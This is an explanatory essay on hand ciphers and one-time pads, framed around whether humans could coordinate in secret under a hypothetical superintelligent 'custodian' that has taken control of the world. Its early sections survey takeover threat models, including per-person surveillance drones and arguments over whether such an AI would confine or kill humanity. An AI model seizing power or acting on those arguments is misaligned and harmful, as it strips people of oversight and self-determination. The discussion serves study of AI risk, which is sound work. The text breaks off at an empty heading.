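# Hand-operable ciphers and superintelligent surveillance of human coordination

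## The custodian AI, its human subjects and the secrets they might keep

A cipher turns a readable message into text that makes sense only to someone who holds a secret. Computers do nearly all enciphering today, but people wrote in cipher for centuries before computers, and some of the old methods need only pencil and paper. One method people can use by hand, the one-time pad, adds a random key letter to each letter of the message. A proof from the 1940s shows that no amount of computing power can recover the message if the key stays secret and nobody uses it twice.

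The literature on AI risk includes a scenario in which a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at every kind of thinking, takes control of the world and leaves humans alive. This custodian AI would hold all decisive power and guard against threats from the people it keeps. Yet its advantage in calculation would not help it read messages encrypted with a properly used one-time pad. It is harder to say how much that would help people who wanted to organise in secret, because a cipher covers only a small part of what secret organising involves.

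Most of the evidence on whether people could keep secrets from a custodian AI comes from cryptographers, historians of espionage and sensor engineers. Little has been written about custodian AIs themselves. Much of that writing consists of forum posts and comments, and the numbers in it are guesses.

### Why an AI might keep people at all

An AI that still depended on human labour would have an obvious reason to keep people alive. That reason disappears once the AI is self-sufficient. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an interview in Asterisk magazine, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls an AI system self-sufficient when it comes with the factories, mines, chip plants and robots to maintain and expand itself without human work. Such a system would carry on even if a plague killed everyone. A custodian with all decisive power is presumably self-sufficient, so human survival has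 to depend on something else.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, argues that AIs would keep humans alive out of a slight regard for their welfare, which the AIs might pick up from training on human writing. The essay compares this to people discovering a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which most would not let die out if saving it took almost no resources and was completely safe. Keeping humans alive would meet those conditions only once the AI's advantage was large enough to cover any future danger they might pose. On this account humans live well but never regain power. One commenter replied that the balance is fragile, since an AI that valued people slightly less would let them go extinct and one that valued them slightly more would share power.

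Others think the small sacrifice needed to spare humans is little reason to expect a superintelligence to make it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates that a superintelligence would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its income if it left a gap in a shell of solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and he does not give that sum to strangers who ask for it. The custodian scenario is therefore one of several possibilities, and some of the people who have argued about it most think it is unlikely.

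### The dispute over guarding humans

Writers on the subject usually say that a custodian would care what its subjects were planning because people who had built one superintelligence might build another, or a weapon. In the comments on Cotra's 2022 essay about how ordinary training methods could lead to an AI takeover, a reader asked why a god would bother to take over from the ants. Cotra answered that an AI with godlike abilities might well leave Earth alone, since that would require it to give up very little. By "takeover", Cotra meant the earlier measures an AI would use to stop humans regaining control while it was still vulnerable to them. Another commenter objected that humans left alone could build a second AI that threatened the first, and guessed that the first would want to cripple human computing.

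The reply proposed that a ruling AI could police humans by assigning each person several small superintelligent drones, which would watch continually and restrain any physical action. The AI could also put controls into every computer and robot. People could then live in great wealth without being able to build anything dangerous. The commenter's example of a danger was vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would destroy everything it reached. The commenter estimated that this policing would use a tiny portion of the solar system's resources.

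The objector doubted that it would hold for long enough. By their rough estimate, life could last 10^36 years in the universe. In that time, someone as gifted as Srinivasa Ramanujan, the largely self-taught Indian mathematician, might work out the basics of an AI in their head and share them. They might also find a hidden place or an unexpected material for running the computation, where the drones were not looking.

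Over a long enough time, even a tiny yearly risk makes a lapse likely. If the custodian had a one-in-a-billion chance of a serious lapse each year, it would have less than a one-in-a-hundred chance of avoiding one for the five billion years or so that the Sun has left, the shorter span the objector mentioned. This assumes that the risk stays constant, which is the weak point of any argument from immense time. A custodian with a million years of practice would probably be better at its job than a new one, while its subjects, if it controlled their technology, might be no better at keeping secrets from it.

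Another comment in the thread disputed the need for close watching. With far more computing power than anyone could assemble on Earth, the ruling AI could let people build what they liked and defeat whatever they built. The objector accepted the size of the gap but questioned the conclusion, because although an army of a billion soldiers would barely notice an army of a hundred, nobody has comparable experience of fights between minds of different levels. Nine days later the objector added that the argument works even if the rival AI is not a mortal danger, as long as living with the threat would be notably more burdensome than killing everyone.

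That last point changes the question from whether a custodian could contain people to whether containing them would be easier than killing them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares sides with the objector. He writes that disassembling humanity sounds much easier than building monitoring that can detect and stop every attempt at a competing superintelligence while the humans try to subvert it, and asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" He gives a low probability to a future in which humanity survives confined to the solar system at a low level of technology.

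Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious inconvenience from humans well below one in a billion. A trillionth of present-day humanity's resources is about $100 a year. A later commenter in the same discussion wrote that several AI police per person would cost little even compared with feeding that person. Christiano made an exception for weak AIs in the middle of a conflict, for which killing humans might be the easiest way to be sure they caused no trouble.

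None of these writers gives a model to support their estimates, though the resources needed to watch everyone are partly an engineering question about sensors and processing. Christiano's side has the stronger argument when the custodian is already secure, because keeping people can take many times the resources that killing them would and still take too little to matter to an AI with even a faint preference for keeping them. Soares's argument is stronger for the early period, when the AI has rivals or is short of resources.

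Good secrecy can therefore harm the people under guard as well as help them, because anything that increases the effort of watching them, including an unbreakable cipher, also increases the effort of keeping them. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* addresses a related problem with a bargaining model of war, in which two sides fight when they cannot find or keep a deal that both would prefer to fighting. He expects two causes of failure to be especially likely between humans and AIs: each side misjudges the other, and neither can make its promises binding. He writes about AI of broadly human ability, which is far weaker than a custodian, but both problems are relevant to ciphers. Subjects who can exchange messages that the custodian cannot read will find it harder to convince the custodian that they are planning nothing.

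Heavy suppression also has a downside, at least for an AI that wants something from its subjects. *Living with AGI*, a forum post, imagines an AI that keeps contented humans in reserve as emergency problem-solvers. A commenter notes that too little control risks rebellion and too much destroys the independent thinking that made people worth keeping. How much a custodian would have to restrict, and whether that would include mathematics lessons or private letters, depends on where secret planning is easiest to stop.

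### Messages, keys and watchers

The readable message is the plaintext. Its enciphered form is the ciphertext, and the secret that turns one into the other is the key. Hand ciphers commonly treat letters as numbers, with A as 0, B as 1 and so on up to Z as 25, and they add in a way that wraps round at 26, just as hours on a clock wrap round at 12. Whenever a sum reaches 26 or more, the writer subtracts 26. If p is a plaintext letter, k the key letter beneath it and c the resulting ciphertext letter, then

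c = (p + k) mod 26, and p = (c − k) mod 26,

where "mod 26" stands for the wrapping. Here is the word MEET with the key RKZH:

| | 1st letter | 2nd letter | 3rd letter | 4th letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | M = 12 | E = 4 | E = 4 | T = 19 |
| Key | R = 17 | K = 10 | Z = 25 | H = 7 |
| Sum | 29 | 14 | 29 | 26 |
| After wrapping | 3 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Ciphertext | D | O | D | A |

The reader, who has the same key, subtracts it from the ciphertext and adds 26 to any negative result. For the first letter, 3 − 17 is −14, and adding 26 gives 12, which is M. A child who can add and subtract can do this slowly. The two Es in the plaintext became an O and a D, and the two Ds in the ciphertext stand for an M and an E.

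Cryptographers judge a cipher on the assumption that the opponent knows the method and lacks only the key. The Dutch-born cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out this rule in 1883 because armies lose codebooks and equipment, and soldiers talk. The assumption is realistic for a superintelligent custodian, which will know every published cipher and quickly guess most unpublished ones. A group therefore can't count on a private method for protection and has to rely entirely on keeping its key secret.

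A passive watcher only reads messages in transit, while an active watcher can also alter, delay or forge them. A custodian that runs the post and the networks is an active watcher whenever it chooses to be. Both kinds of watcher work between the endpoints, which are the people and places where a message is readable, before enciphering or after deciphering. A cipher has no effect at the endpoints, so a drone looking over the writer's shoulder can read MEET off the page without having to decipher DODA.

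### The chain that secret coordination needs

Two people who want to plan something the custodian would stop need several things besides a good cipher.

| Step | What the two people need | How the custodian could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Make a key | Random letters, as many as they will ever write | Watch them make it, or predict a poor source of randomness |
| Share the key | A private moment together | See the page as it changes hands |
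| Write | A place where nobody sees paper, pencil or hand | Read the plaintext at the endpoint |
| Send | A channel that carries the ciphertext | Block it, or note who writes to whom |
| Read | A second private place | Read the plaintext at the other endpoint |
| Trust | Grounds to think the message genuine and the partner loyal | Forge messages, or recruit an informer |
| Act | Tools, materials and freedom of movement | Guard the materials, or restrain the person |

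The proof about one-time pads applies only to the content of messages passed in the fourth step. It assumes the first two steps have succeeded, because it starts from a random key that both people hold and nobody else has seen.

The custodian has to notice only one of the seven steps. If each step had a 90% chance of escaping notice, independently of the others, all seven would escape notice a little less than half the time. The risk also grows with each message, and a group that plans anything large writes more than one. If every act of writing, sending and reading had a 99% chance of escaping notice, a hundred messages would give the custodian three hundred opportunities, and the group would escape notice about one time in twenty. Real steps are seldom independent, though. A room that hides the writer one day probably hides the writer the next, so people with one safe place would have much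 better odds than these.

The custodian can also choose which step of a plan to block, and it need not choose the messages. The objector's lone genius needs several steps to succeed. The first, working out an AI in one's head, leaves nothing on paper for a drone to see. A hand cipher could help with the second, sharing the idea, if the genius and at least one other person already held a key. They would then still need somewhere to run the computation. Of the measures in the thread under Cotra's essay, the controls inside every computer and robot act only on this last step, and they would work just as well if the custodian never read a letter.

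## Why unlimited computing power cannot break a one-time pad

A custodian AI that intercepts a one-time pad message has the ciphertext, knows the method and has unlimited computing power, but none of these helps it recover the plaintext. Anyone can verify this with pencil and paper.

### Trying every key

Suppose two people share the random key 17, 4, 9, 21, and one wants to tell the other to move at dawn. Numbering the letters from A as 0, DAWN is 3, 0, 22, 13. Adding the key gives 20, 4, 31, 34. Subtracting 26 from the numbers above 25 leaves 20, 4, 5, 8, so the sender writes UEFI.

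The custodian picks up UEFI and tries every key. There are 26 × 26 × 26 × 26 = 456,976 keys of four letters, and a cheap computer can run through them in under a second. These are four of the results:

| Key tried | UEFI minus the key | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 17, 4, 9, 21 | 3, 0, 22, 13 | DAWN |
| 17, 10, 13, 24 | 3, 20, 18, 10 | DUSK |
| 7, 16, 17, 21 | 13, 14, 14, 13 | NOON |
| 4, 5, 8, 25 | 16, 25, 23, 9 | QZXJ |

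Every four-letter text appears in the full list exactly once, because for each text exactly one key would have turned it into UEFI. A faster computer would finish the list sooner, but the custodian still couldn't tell from it that the message was DAWN, because it could have written out the same list before anyone sent anything.

If the writer instead adds the same number to all four letters, there are only 26 keys and 26 possible readings. If the message was DAWN, the only English words among them are DAWN and HEAR, and the rest are gibberish such as EBXO and PMIZ. Trying every key therefore leaves two possibilities, and a slightly longer message would usually leave one. Cryptographers call the length at which only one reading is likely to remain the unicity distance. As Stinson (1995) points out in the textbook *Cryptography*, adding a number to each letter becomes unbreakable once the writer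 picks a new random number for every letter.

### Shannon's definition and the proof

People used the pad for about three decades believing it was unbreakable, but they had no proof. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a proof in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He had worked it out earlier; the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie writes in *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography* (2015) that a classified 1945 report already contained everything in the 1949 paper.

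Shannon first had to say what "unbreakable" means. He thought of the watcher as someone who starts with opinions about what the message might be, some likelier than others, and he asked whether seeing the ciphertext would change them. A cipher has perfect secrecy if it never does:

P(M = m | C = c) = P(M = m)

Here M is the message, C is the ciphertext, and the upright bar means "given that". The right-hand side is the probability the watcher gives to some message m before the interception, and the left-hand side is the probability after seeing the ciphertext c. The two must be equal for every message and every ciphertext. Reyzin's university lecture notes, *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*, spell out that this must hold whatever probabilities the watcher started with. Better judgement therefore does not help a watcher get more from the ciphertext.

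The proof that the pad meets this definition uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(M = m | C = c) = P(C = c | M = m) × P(M = m) / P(C = c)

Take a message of n letters. If the message is m, the ciphertext comes out as c only when the key is c − m, worked out letter by letter with wrapping. That is one key out of 26ⁿ equally likely ones, so

P(C = c | M = m) = 1/26ⁿ

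and this is the same number for every m. The bottom of the fraction, P(C = c), is the overall chance of seeing c. To get it, average the chance of c over all the messages the writer might have sent, weighting each by its probability. Since that chance is 1/26ⁿ for all of them, the average is 1/26ⁿ too. The two cancel, which leaves P(M = m), the probability the watcher started with.

The proof needs four things to be true of the key, and each does its work at a particular point.

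The key has to be as long as the message, or some messages m will have no possible key c − m. For example, a two-letter key that repeats shifts the first and third letters by the same amount. No such key could turn DUSK into UEFI, which takes a shift of 17 for the first letter and 13 for the third, so a watcher who knew that the key repeated could rule out DUSK.

The figure 1/26ⁿ depends on every key being equally likely. If the key that decrypts a ciphertext to DAWN were twice as likely as the key that decrypts it to DUSK, a watcher who had thought the two words equally probable would now favour DAWN by two to one. Writers can introduce this kind of bias by rejecting keys that look unsafe. Once in 456,976 times, a random four-letter key will be 0, 0, 0, 0, which enciphers DAWN as DAWN. The writer may be tempted to throw that key away, but a watcher who knows that writers do so can conclude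 from the ciphertext DAWN that the message was something else. If writers rejected every key containing a zero, no letter could stand for itself, and the watcher could rule out about one in seven four-letter texts.

The key also has to be secret, because the proof depends on the probability the watcher assigns to each possible key. If the watcher's drone has photographed the key page, the watcher assigns probability 1 to one key and 0 to the rest. Partial leaks do limited harm here, since a watcher who has seen only the first key number learns the first letter of the message but nothing about the other three.

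Finally, the proof covers only a key used for a single message. Suppose the writer sends DAWN on Monday and DUSK on Tuesday and uses the key 17, 4, 9, 21 both times. The ciphertexts are UEFI and UYBF. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the key and leaves 0, 6, 4, 3, which is also DAWN minus DUSK. The custodian can see from the 0 that both messages start with the same letter. The subtraction cuts the number of possible pairs of four-letter messages from about 209 billion to 456,976, and in most of those at least one message is nonsense. Longer messages leave fewer sensible pairs, and American codebreakers in the Venona project read Soviet messages because keys had been reused in this way.

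Reusing a key also makes any leaked plaintext dangerous. If the custodian learns by other means that UEFI meant DAWN, it can subtract DAWN from UEFI to recover the key, as Stinson notes. The recovered key is useless if the writer never uses it again.

A one-time pad can use methods other than addition. Stinson gives another of Shannon's results, for ciphers with equally many keys, messages and ciphertexts. Such a cipher has perfect secrecy exactly when all keys are equally likely and, for each message and ciphertext, exactly one key turns the message into the ciphertext. Any 26-by-26 table with every letter once in each row and once in each column would work, so people could look up their letters instead of doing arithmetic.

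### Why a shorter key will not do

A one-time pad is inconvenient because its key must be as long as everything the user will ever encrypt with it. Shannon proved that no cipher can achieve perfect secrecy with a shorter key, because perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages.

If a cipher has perfect secrecy, every message that was possible before the watcher saw a ciphertext, say UEFI, must still be possible afterwards. So each message needs a key that deciphers UEFI to it. The same key cannot decipher UEFI to two messages, because the intended reader would not know which one the writer meant. There must therefore be at least as many keys as messages. If the writer had only 1,000 keys, UEFI could stand for at most 1,000 texts, and the watcher could rule out at least 455,976 of the 456,976 possible four-letter texts.

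The amount of key needed depends on the number of messages the writer might send, which can be much smaller than the number of texts that would fit on the page. Two people who need to say only "dawn" or "dusk" can share the result of one coin toss. On heads the writer sends the true word, and on tails the other one. A watcher who reads "dusk" and knows the scheme, but not the result of the toss, learns nothing about which word was meant. With an agreed list of 26 orders, numbered 0 to 25, each order sent uses one key letter. Groups short of key can save a lot this way if they foresee what they will want to say.

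The theorem also gives a quick test for schemes that seem too good to be true. *Unbreakable streams, Impossible One Time Pads* (2024), a forum post by a writer called felix, proposes starting from three random characters and renewing the key indefinitely by sending new key material inside the messages. If the characters are letters, there are 17,576 possible starting keys. If the recipient can reliably decipher a long message from the starting key, each key gives at most one reading of it. An attacker who tries every key therefore has at most 17,576 readings to consider, however the key is later renewed.

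Nearly all everyday encryption deliberately uses keys shorter than Shannon's bound requires, because its designers want one short key to protect a great deal of text. They settle for computational security, in which the ciphertext contains enough information to determine the message, but the designers hope that extracting it takes too long. Reyzin gets from the pad to this bound in three pages and then more or less leaves the subject of unlimited opponents, since the pad is secure against them and no cipher with a shorter key can be. Everything after that has to assume a limit on the opponent's computing power, which is a bad assumption for people facing a superintelligence to rely on.

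### What the custodian still knows

The proof applies only to messages of the same length. If the only plans under discussion were DAWN and MIDNIGHT, a four-letter ciphertext would reveal which one was chosen. Senders can prevent this by extending every message to a fixed length, which uses more key. An observer can still see that a message was sent, when and, usually, by whom. Shannon treated hiding a message's existence, for example with invisible ink, as a separate kind of secrecy and left it out of his theory.

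Those facts can shift the custodian's opinion before it looks at the ciphertext. If a group writes only when it is about to do something, any message is a warning, whatever its content. This is consistent with perfect secrecy. The "before" probability in Shannon's definition already accounts for everything the custodian knows, including that somebody has just sent four letters at ten at night, and the definition requires only that seeing the letters themselves doesn't change that probability.

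The ciphertext also doesn't change what the custodian could already guess from knowing the people. Every text of the right length fits the ciphertext equally well, but some were more plausible than others beforehand, and they remain so. Why Is This Interesting?'s *The One-Time Pad Edition*, a newsletter piece, makes a common mistake when it describes the trial of every key as producing every message of that length, "all equally plausible". Suppose the custodian has noticed the pair going to bed early and gives 95% to "dawn" and 5% to "dusk". Once it has the ciphertext UEFI, Bayes' rule multiplies both figures by the same 1/456,976, so the odds stay at nineteen to one and the custodian is still 95% sure of "dawn". It is also 95% sure that the key was 17, 4, 9, 21, which helps only if somebody uses that key again.

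A one-time pad can't hide what an observer can already guess, and this matters more with a superintelligence than with an ordinary police force. A custodian that has watched two people since birth may be able to guess most of what they would write to each other, in which case even perfect encryption hides little from it. The pad is most useful when the message is hard to predict, and one way to make it so is to leave the decision to chance. If one of the pair chooses between dawn and dusk by tossing a coin where nothing can see it, knowing that person well doesn't help, and the custodian has only a 50% chance of guessing the choice until it sees them move.

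The custodian cannot confirm a guess about the message from the ciphertext alone. With an ordinary cipher, a guess at part of the message often leads to a key, and if that key turns the rest of the text into good English, the guess was right. With a one-time pad, a guess leads to a key that applies only to that message, so the custodian needs other evidence to check the guess.

### Whether a superintelligence could find a flaw

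In 1841 Edgar Allan Poe, a writer and amateur cryptographer, declared that "human ingenuity cannot concoct a cipher which human ingenuity cannot resolve", which Reyzin quotes as the popular view. The claim seems even safer if the codebreaker is a superintelligence, and recent events suggest that it holds for most ciphers.

HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was designed to withstand quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography, found a much better attack in about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the work needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The experts' earlier failure to break HAWK was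 therefore not a sound reason to trust it.

HAWK's security, however, depended on an open question, so the model did not overturn a theorem. HAWK relies on the supposed difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that efficiently finding a certain hidden symmetry in the grid would lead to an attack, but had left open whether anyone could do so. The model found such a symmetry. The one-time pad's proof leaves no question of this kind open. It does not assume that any problem is hard or that the watcher has a particular kind of computer, so it holds even against a quantum computer.

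Several sweeping remarks about the end of secrecy apply only to schemes like HAWK. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who could imagine aliens with enough mathematics to break every encryption algorithm, but thought this a real danger only for public-key encryption, which lets strangers agree on a secret in the open. The article suggests that AI may soon do what he imagined aliens doing. Matthew Green, another cryptographer, whom Willison (2026) quoted the day after the HAWK announcement, was more hopeful because AI could also show which hard problems deserve trust, unless it undermines all of them. Even then, the one-time pad would remain as secure as it is now, because its security doesn't depend on a hard problem.

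A one-time pad would stay secure even if P equals NP, which means that whenever a computer can quickly check a solution to a problem, it can also quickly find one. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo (1995) describes five worlds we might be living in, depending on how some unsolved problems turn out. In the one where P equals NP, he writes, "Any code that could be developed could be broken just as easily." Keeping the method secret wouldn't help, because a computer could reconstruct it from a few samples. His claim is true of the codes he was writing about, which depend on hard problems, but taken literally it is false of the pad. Breaking a short-key cipher is a search for a key, and a codebreaker can check each candidate by seeing whether it gives sensible text. With a pad, every sensible text of the right length passes that check. An algorithm that finds solutions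 instantly would return DAWN or DUSK or NOON, with no reason to prefer any of them.

Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists ways an AI could get around mathematical results that seem to limit it. The proofs might contain errors or rest on false conjectures. The AI might accept approximate answers, exploit the fact that typical cases are easier than the worst ones, or use more hardware. Most of these make a search easier, which doesn't help against the pad because no search can single out the right message. The pad's security also doesn't rest on a conjecture. Its proof could contain an error, as any proof could, but a reader can write out the one-letter case by hand, as a table of 26 messages by 26 keys, and check that each ciphertext letter appears once in every row. Longer messages repeat that case with a fresh key letter for each letter.

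Two of the routes on Gwern's list remain open. The proof may not apply to the situation at hand, and the AI may change the problem. Gwern's examples come from the American National Security Agency, which intercepted computers in the post to plant hardware in them, tapped cables and stole keys. He concludes that the difficulty of the underlying mathematics is often among the least important factors in a system's security. A pad doesn't need a computer, which removes many of those openings, but its page of numbers still has to exist somewhere. In a comment on Schneier's *The History of One-Time Pads and the Origins of SIGABA* (2009), a reader who had handled secret keys wrote that, among other things, people have to store unused keys where nobody can get at them unnoticed, destroy the used ones and be able to confirm their destruction.

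Forum arguments about whether a superintelligence "could crack anything" often fail to separate the cipher from its surroundings. People who think AI risk is exaggerated sometimes say that it is mathematically impossible for an AI to crack all cryptography. This has been proven for the one-time pad, but for almost no other cipher. *Rich domain*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, advises assuming that a smarter mind will find "the tiniest loophole" in our reasoning about how safe we are, but it applies this advice more to some settings than to others. It ranks settings by how firmly people can limit what might happen in them, from noughts and crosses as a purely logical game to the real world. No intelligence can beat a careful player at the logical game, but across a real table it could distract the player or alter the board. In one of the page's examples, an evolutionary algorithm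 made a clock circuit by turning transistors into a radio, which nobody checking the circuit as a clock would have thought to look for. Shannon's theorem sets a firm limit on breaking the pad, as logic does in noughts and crosses, but a person enciphering DAWN in a kitchen is in the real world.

Felix's post on unbreakable streams argues that no physical source gives perfectly random keys, and that the structure of language therefore gives an AI a way to break any pad. The first claim is fair. Suppose each key letter is drawn separately and every letter's probability is within 1% of 1/26. If a watcher knew the exact bias and had thought DAWN and DUSK equally likely, the ciphertext could raise the probability of one of them to about 52% at most. For two hundred-letter messages, the probability of one could rise from 50% to about 88% if every bias favored it, though usually the biases would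 mostly cancel out. People who write long messages therefore have reason to take care with their dice. The second claim fails because the structure of language affects how likely each message was beforehand, and with an even key the ciphertext adds nothing to that, however well the watcher understands English.

*The Power of Intelligence* argues that chaos puts provable limits on some abilities, because atomic-scale uncertainty that no measurement can remove grows until large-scale motion becomes unpredictable. Codebreaking has a limit too, since a superintelligence without the key is no better than a child at reading a message encrypted with a properly used pad. But a limit on one ability needn't hold a capable planner back for long. In the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter observes that a well-behaved AI asked for plans instead of predictions would come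 up with plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. A custodian could likewise post a drone at each door before sunrise without deciphering UEFI.

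## Hand ciphers with short keys and what AI codebreaking does to them

Two people who expect to exchange messages totalling ten thousand letters need a one-time pad of the same length, and each has to hide a copy until they use it. They can memorise a short key instead, so that a search of the house won't find it, and they can write for years without meeting to exchange new keys. In return, they give up perfect secrecy and have to hope that the custodian cannot work out the key.

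Designers have struggled to make a short-key hand cipher that is both strong and easy enough to use. According to ScienceBlogs' *The low tech cipher LC4* (2018), computers can now break almost every manual cipher that predates them. Two later designs, Solitaire and ElsieFour, have done better.

### Solitaire

Bruce Schneier devised Solitaire for Neal Stephenson's novel *Cryptonomicon*. He explains in *The Solitaire Encryption Algorithm* that he wanted field agents to be able to communicate without electronics or incriminating tools. They need a pack of 52 cards and two jokers that they can tell apart. The key is the starting order of the deck. The writer rearranges the cards by fixed rules, reads off a key number after each round and adds it to the next plaintext letter, as with a one-time pad.

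A toy deck of eight numbered cards and jokers A and B is enough to show one round:

| Step | Deck afterwards, top card first |
|---|---|
| Start | 2 A 6 4 8 B 1 7 3 5 |
| Move joker A down one place | 2 6 A 4 8 B 1 7 3 5 |
| Move joker B down two places | 2 6 A 4 8 1 7 B 3 5 |
| Swap the cards above the upper joker with those below the lower one | 3 5 A 4 8 1 7 B 2 6 |
| Read the bottom card (6) and move that many cards from the top to just above it | 7 B 2 3 5 A 4 8 1 6 |
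| Read the top card (7), count down that many cards and take the next one's number | No change; the key number is 8 |

With the full deck, the writer subtracts 26 from any key number above 26 and skips the jokers. A reader who starts from the same deck order gets the same key numbers and subtracts them from the ciphertext. A fairly long message can take most of an evening.

The numbers are not quite random. Paul Crowley, in *Problems with Bruce Schneier's "Solitaire"*, generated 26 million of them and found that a key letter matched the one before it 4.45% of the time, rather than the 3.85% expected by chance. Shiu (2019), in *Analysis of Solitaire*, traced most of the excess to the way the rules move cards in large blocks. A typical round leaves at least 45 of the 53 pairs of neighbouring cards together. Sometimes the last cut puts the old top card back on top with the same cards beneath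 it, so the count lands on the same card as before. Shiu estimates that mixing the deck properly would take about 25 rounds per letter, so work that now takes one evening would take about 25 evenings.

Solitaire has a second flaw, which Schneier (2019) calls "a dumb mistake" in *More Cryptanalysis of Solitaire*. When a joker moves down one place, it becomes the second card whether it started at the top of the deck or at the bottom, because a joker at the bottom moves to just below the top card. Two different decks therefore become identical, which reduces the key's variety.

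Neither flaw weakens the cipher much for short messages. Shiu puts the leak from the repeated letters at 0.0005 bits per letter, where a bit is the information in one coin toss, so a hundred-letter message leaks about a twentieth of a bit. Schneier still considered the cipher secure at the lengths people would write by hand. For a long text, Shiu imagines the authorities accusing a dissident of leaking a 10,000-letter document in Solitaire. An expert could subtract the document from the ciphertext and count the repeats in the resulting key. The right document would give about 444 repeats and a wrong one about 385, a gap of roughly three standard deviations. A custodian could use this test to confirm a guess about a message, which it can't do with a one-time pad.

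### ElsieFour

Kaminsky's cipher ElsieFour (2017), or LC4 for short, uses 36 tiles in a six-by-six grid. Each tile carries one character, which stands for a number. The signs # and _ stand for 0 and 1, the digits 2 to 9 for themselves, and the letters A to Z for 10 to 35. The key is the arrangement of the tiles, and a marker starts on the top left one.

The left grid below is Kaminsky's example, which Programming Praxis' *Elsie Four* (2018) reproduces. The right grid is the result of enciphering the letter S.

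| Row | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X V 7 Y D Q | X V 7 2 D Q |
| 2 | # O P A J _ | # O P Y J _ |
| 3 | 3 9 R Z U T | 3 9 R A U T |
| 4 | 8 B 4 5 W C | 8 B 4 Z W C |
| 5 | S G E H M I | I S G 5 H M |
| 6 | K N F 2 6 L | K N F E 6 L |

The marker is on X, which is number 33. Dividing 33 by six gives five with a remainder of three, so the writer starts from S and goes five rows down, wrapping round at the bottom edge, and three columns right. The tile there, 5, is the ciphertext. The writer then slides the row that held S one place to the right, and the column that holds the 5 one place down. Last, the marker moves by the ciphertext tile's number. Dividing five by six gives zero with a remainder of five, so the marker goes five columns right to Q, ready for the next letter.

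Before encrypting the message, the writer runs a few random letters through the grid, throws away the result and sends the random letters unencrypted. The reader runs the same letters through the grid before decrypting. This scrambles the tiles differently each time, so the pair can use one key for many messages.

LC4's main practical weakness is that every letter changes the grid for all later ones. One slip therefore makes the rest of the message unreadable even to people with the key, as the codebreaker George Lasry noted in a comment under the ScienceBlogs article. The Programming Praxis post describes three attempts to encipher Kaminsky's sample by hand, the best of which got fourteen characters right, six of them from the random opening. In *Fashion Meets Hard Encryption* (2018), a blogger strung the tiles as beads on a necklace, using an easier four-by-four grid with only about 2⁴⁴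 keys. The blogger deciphered 30 characters in about 45 minutes, but needed a computer's record of the correct steps to do it. A slip with a one-time pad usually spoils only one letter, and a commenter on Schneier's *LC4* (2018) had taught pads to children of about nine.

The evidence that LC4 is strong is that a few people examined it and did not break it. Lasry judged that two methods that had broken the Chaocipher, an older cipher whose key also changes during encryption, would fail against LC4. A public challenge to decrypt an LC4 message was still unsolved in May 2018. One of Schneier's commenters pointed out that Kaminsky had run his statistical tests on imitation English, which might leave the grid's digits largely untested.

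### How much text gives the key away

Against an opponent with unlimited computing power, a short-key cipher protects only a certain amount of text, and a simple formula gives an estimate of how much. Solitaire's deck has 54 × 53 × 52 × … × 1 possible orders, about 2²³⁷. If all are equally likely, cryptographers say that the key has 237 bits of entropy. A random letter would carry log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that its letters carry only about 1.5 bits each. The difference, 3.2 bits, is the redundancy. The unicity distance is

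U = H / D,

where H is the entropy of the key and D is the redundancy per letter.

To see why, suppose the custodian tries every key on a ciphertext of n letters. There are about 2^(4.7n) texts of that length, and about 2^(1.5n) of them are sensible English. A wrong key produces effectively random text, which makes sense with probability 2^(−3.2n). The custodian should therefore expect about 2^(H − 3.2n) wrong keys to give a sensible message. That number falls to one when n is H/3.2, and soon after that only the right key gives a sensible message.

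For Solitaire this gives 237/3.2, or about 74 letters. LC4 has 36 × 35 × … × 1 keys, about 2¹³⁸. Its larger alphabet raises the redundancy to about 3.7 bits per character, so the unicity distance is about 37 characters. Kaminsky's sample message has 42 characters, including its signature. All text encrypted under one key counts towards the total, so two people who keep an LC4 key for a year will pass the limit in the first week or so. Writing tersely could raise the limit. If it reduced the redundancy to 2 bits per letter, Solitaire's unicity distance would rise to about 119 letters.

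For messages shorter than about 50 letters, Solitaire has more possible deck orders than there are possible texts of the same length. If its key numbers are as evenly spread as they seem, apart from the slight excess of repeats, some deck order will decrypt a 40-letter ciphertext to almost any 40-letter text, so even unlimited computing would reveal very little about the message. But the pair would need to share a freshly shuffled deck for each such message, which would in effect be a one-time pad with a lot of extra work.

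These figures also assume a random key, but few people can memorise a random order of 54 cards. Most would memorise a phrase instead and use its letters to arrange the deck. The deck then has only as many likely orders as there are likely phrases. At 1.5 bits per letter, a 40-letter sentence has about 60 bits of entropy, and 19 letters of ciphertext are enough to determine the key. A thousand computers, each testing a billion phrases a second, could test 2⁶⁰ phrases in about two weeks.

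Taking the key from a book is no better. Allard (2019), in *SPIRALE*, describes a hand cipher with a 28-letter key and claims that it matches the 128-bit keys of computer ciphers. But Allard suggests taking the key from the first and last lines of a page in an agreed book. If there are 200 million books of 300 pages each, there are 60 billion possible pages, fewer than 2³⁶. A custodian with a complete library could try them all almost immediately, and would need about 11 letters of text to recognise the right key.

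### Trying every key

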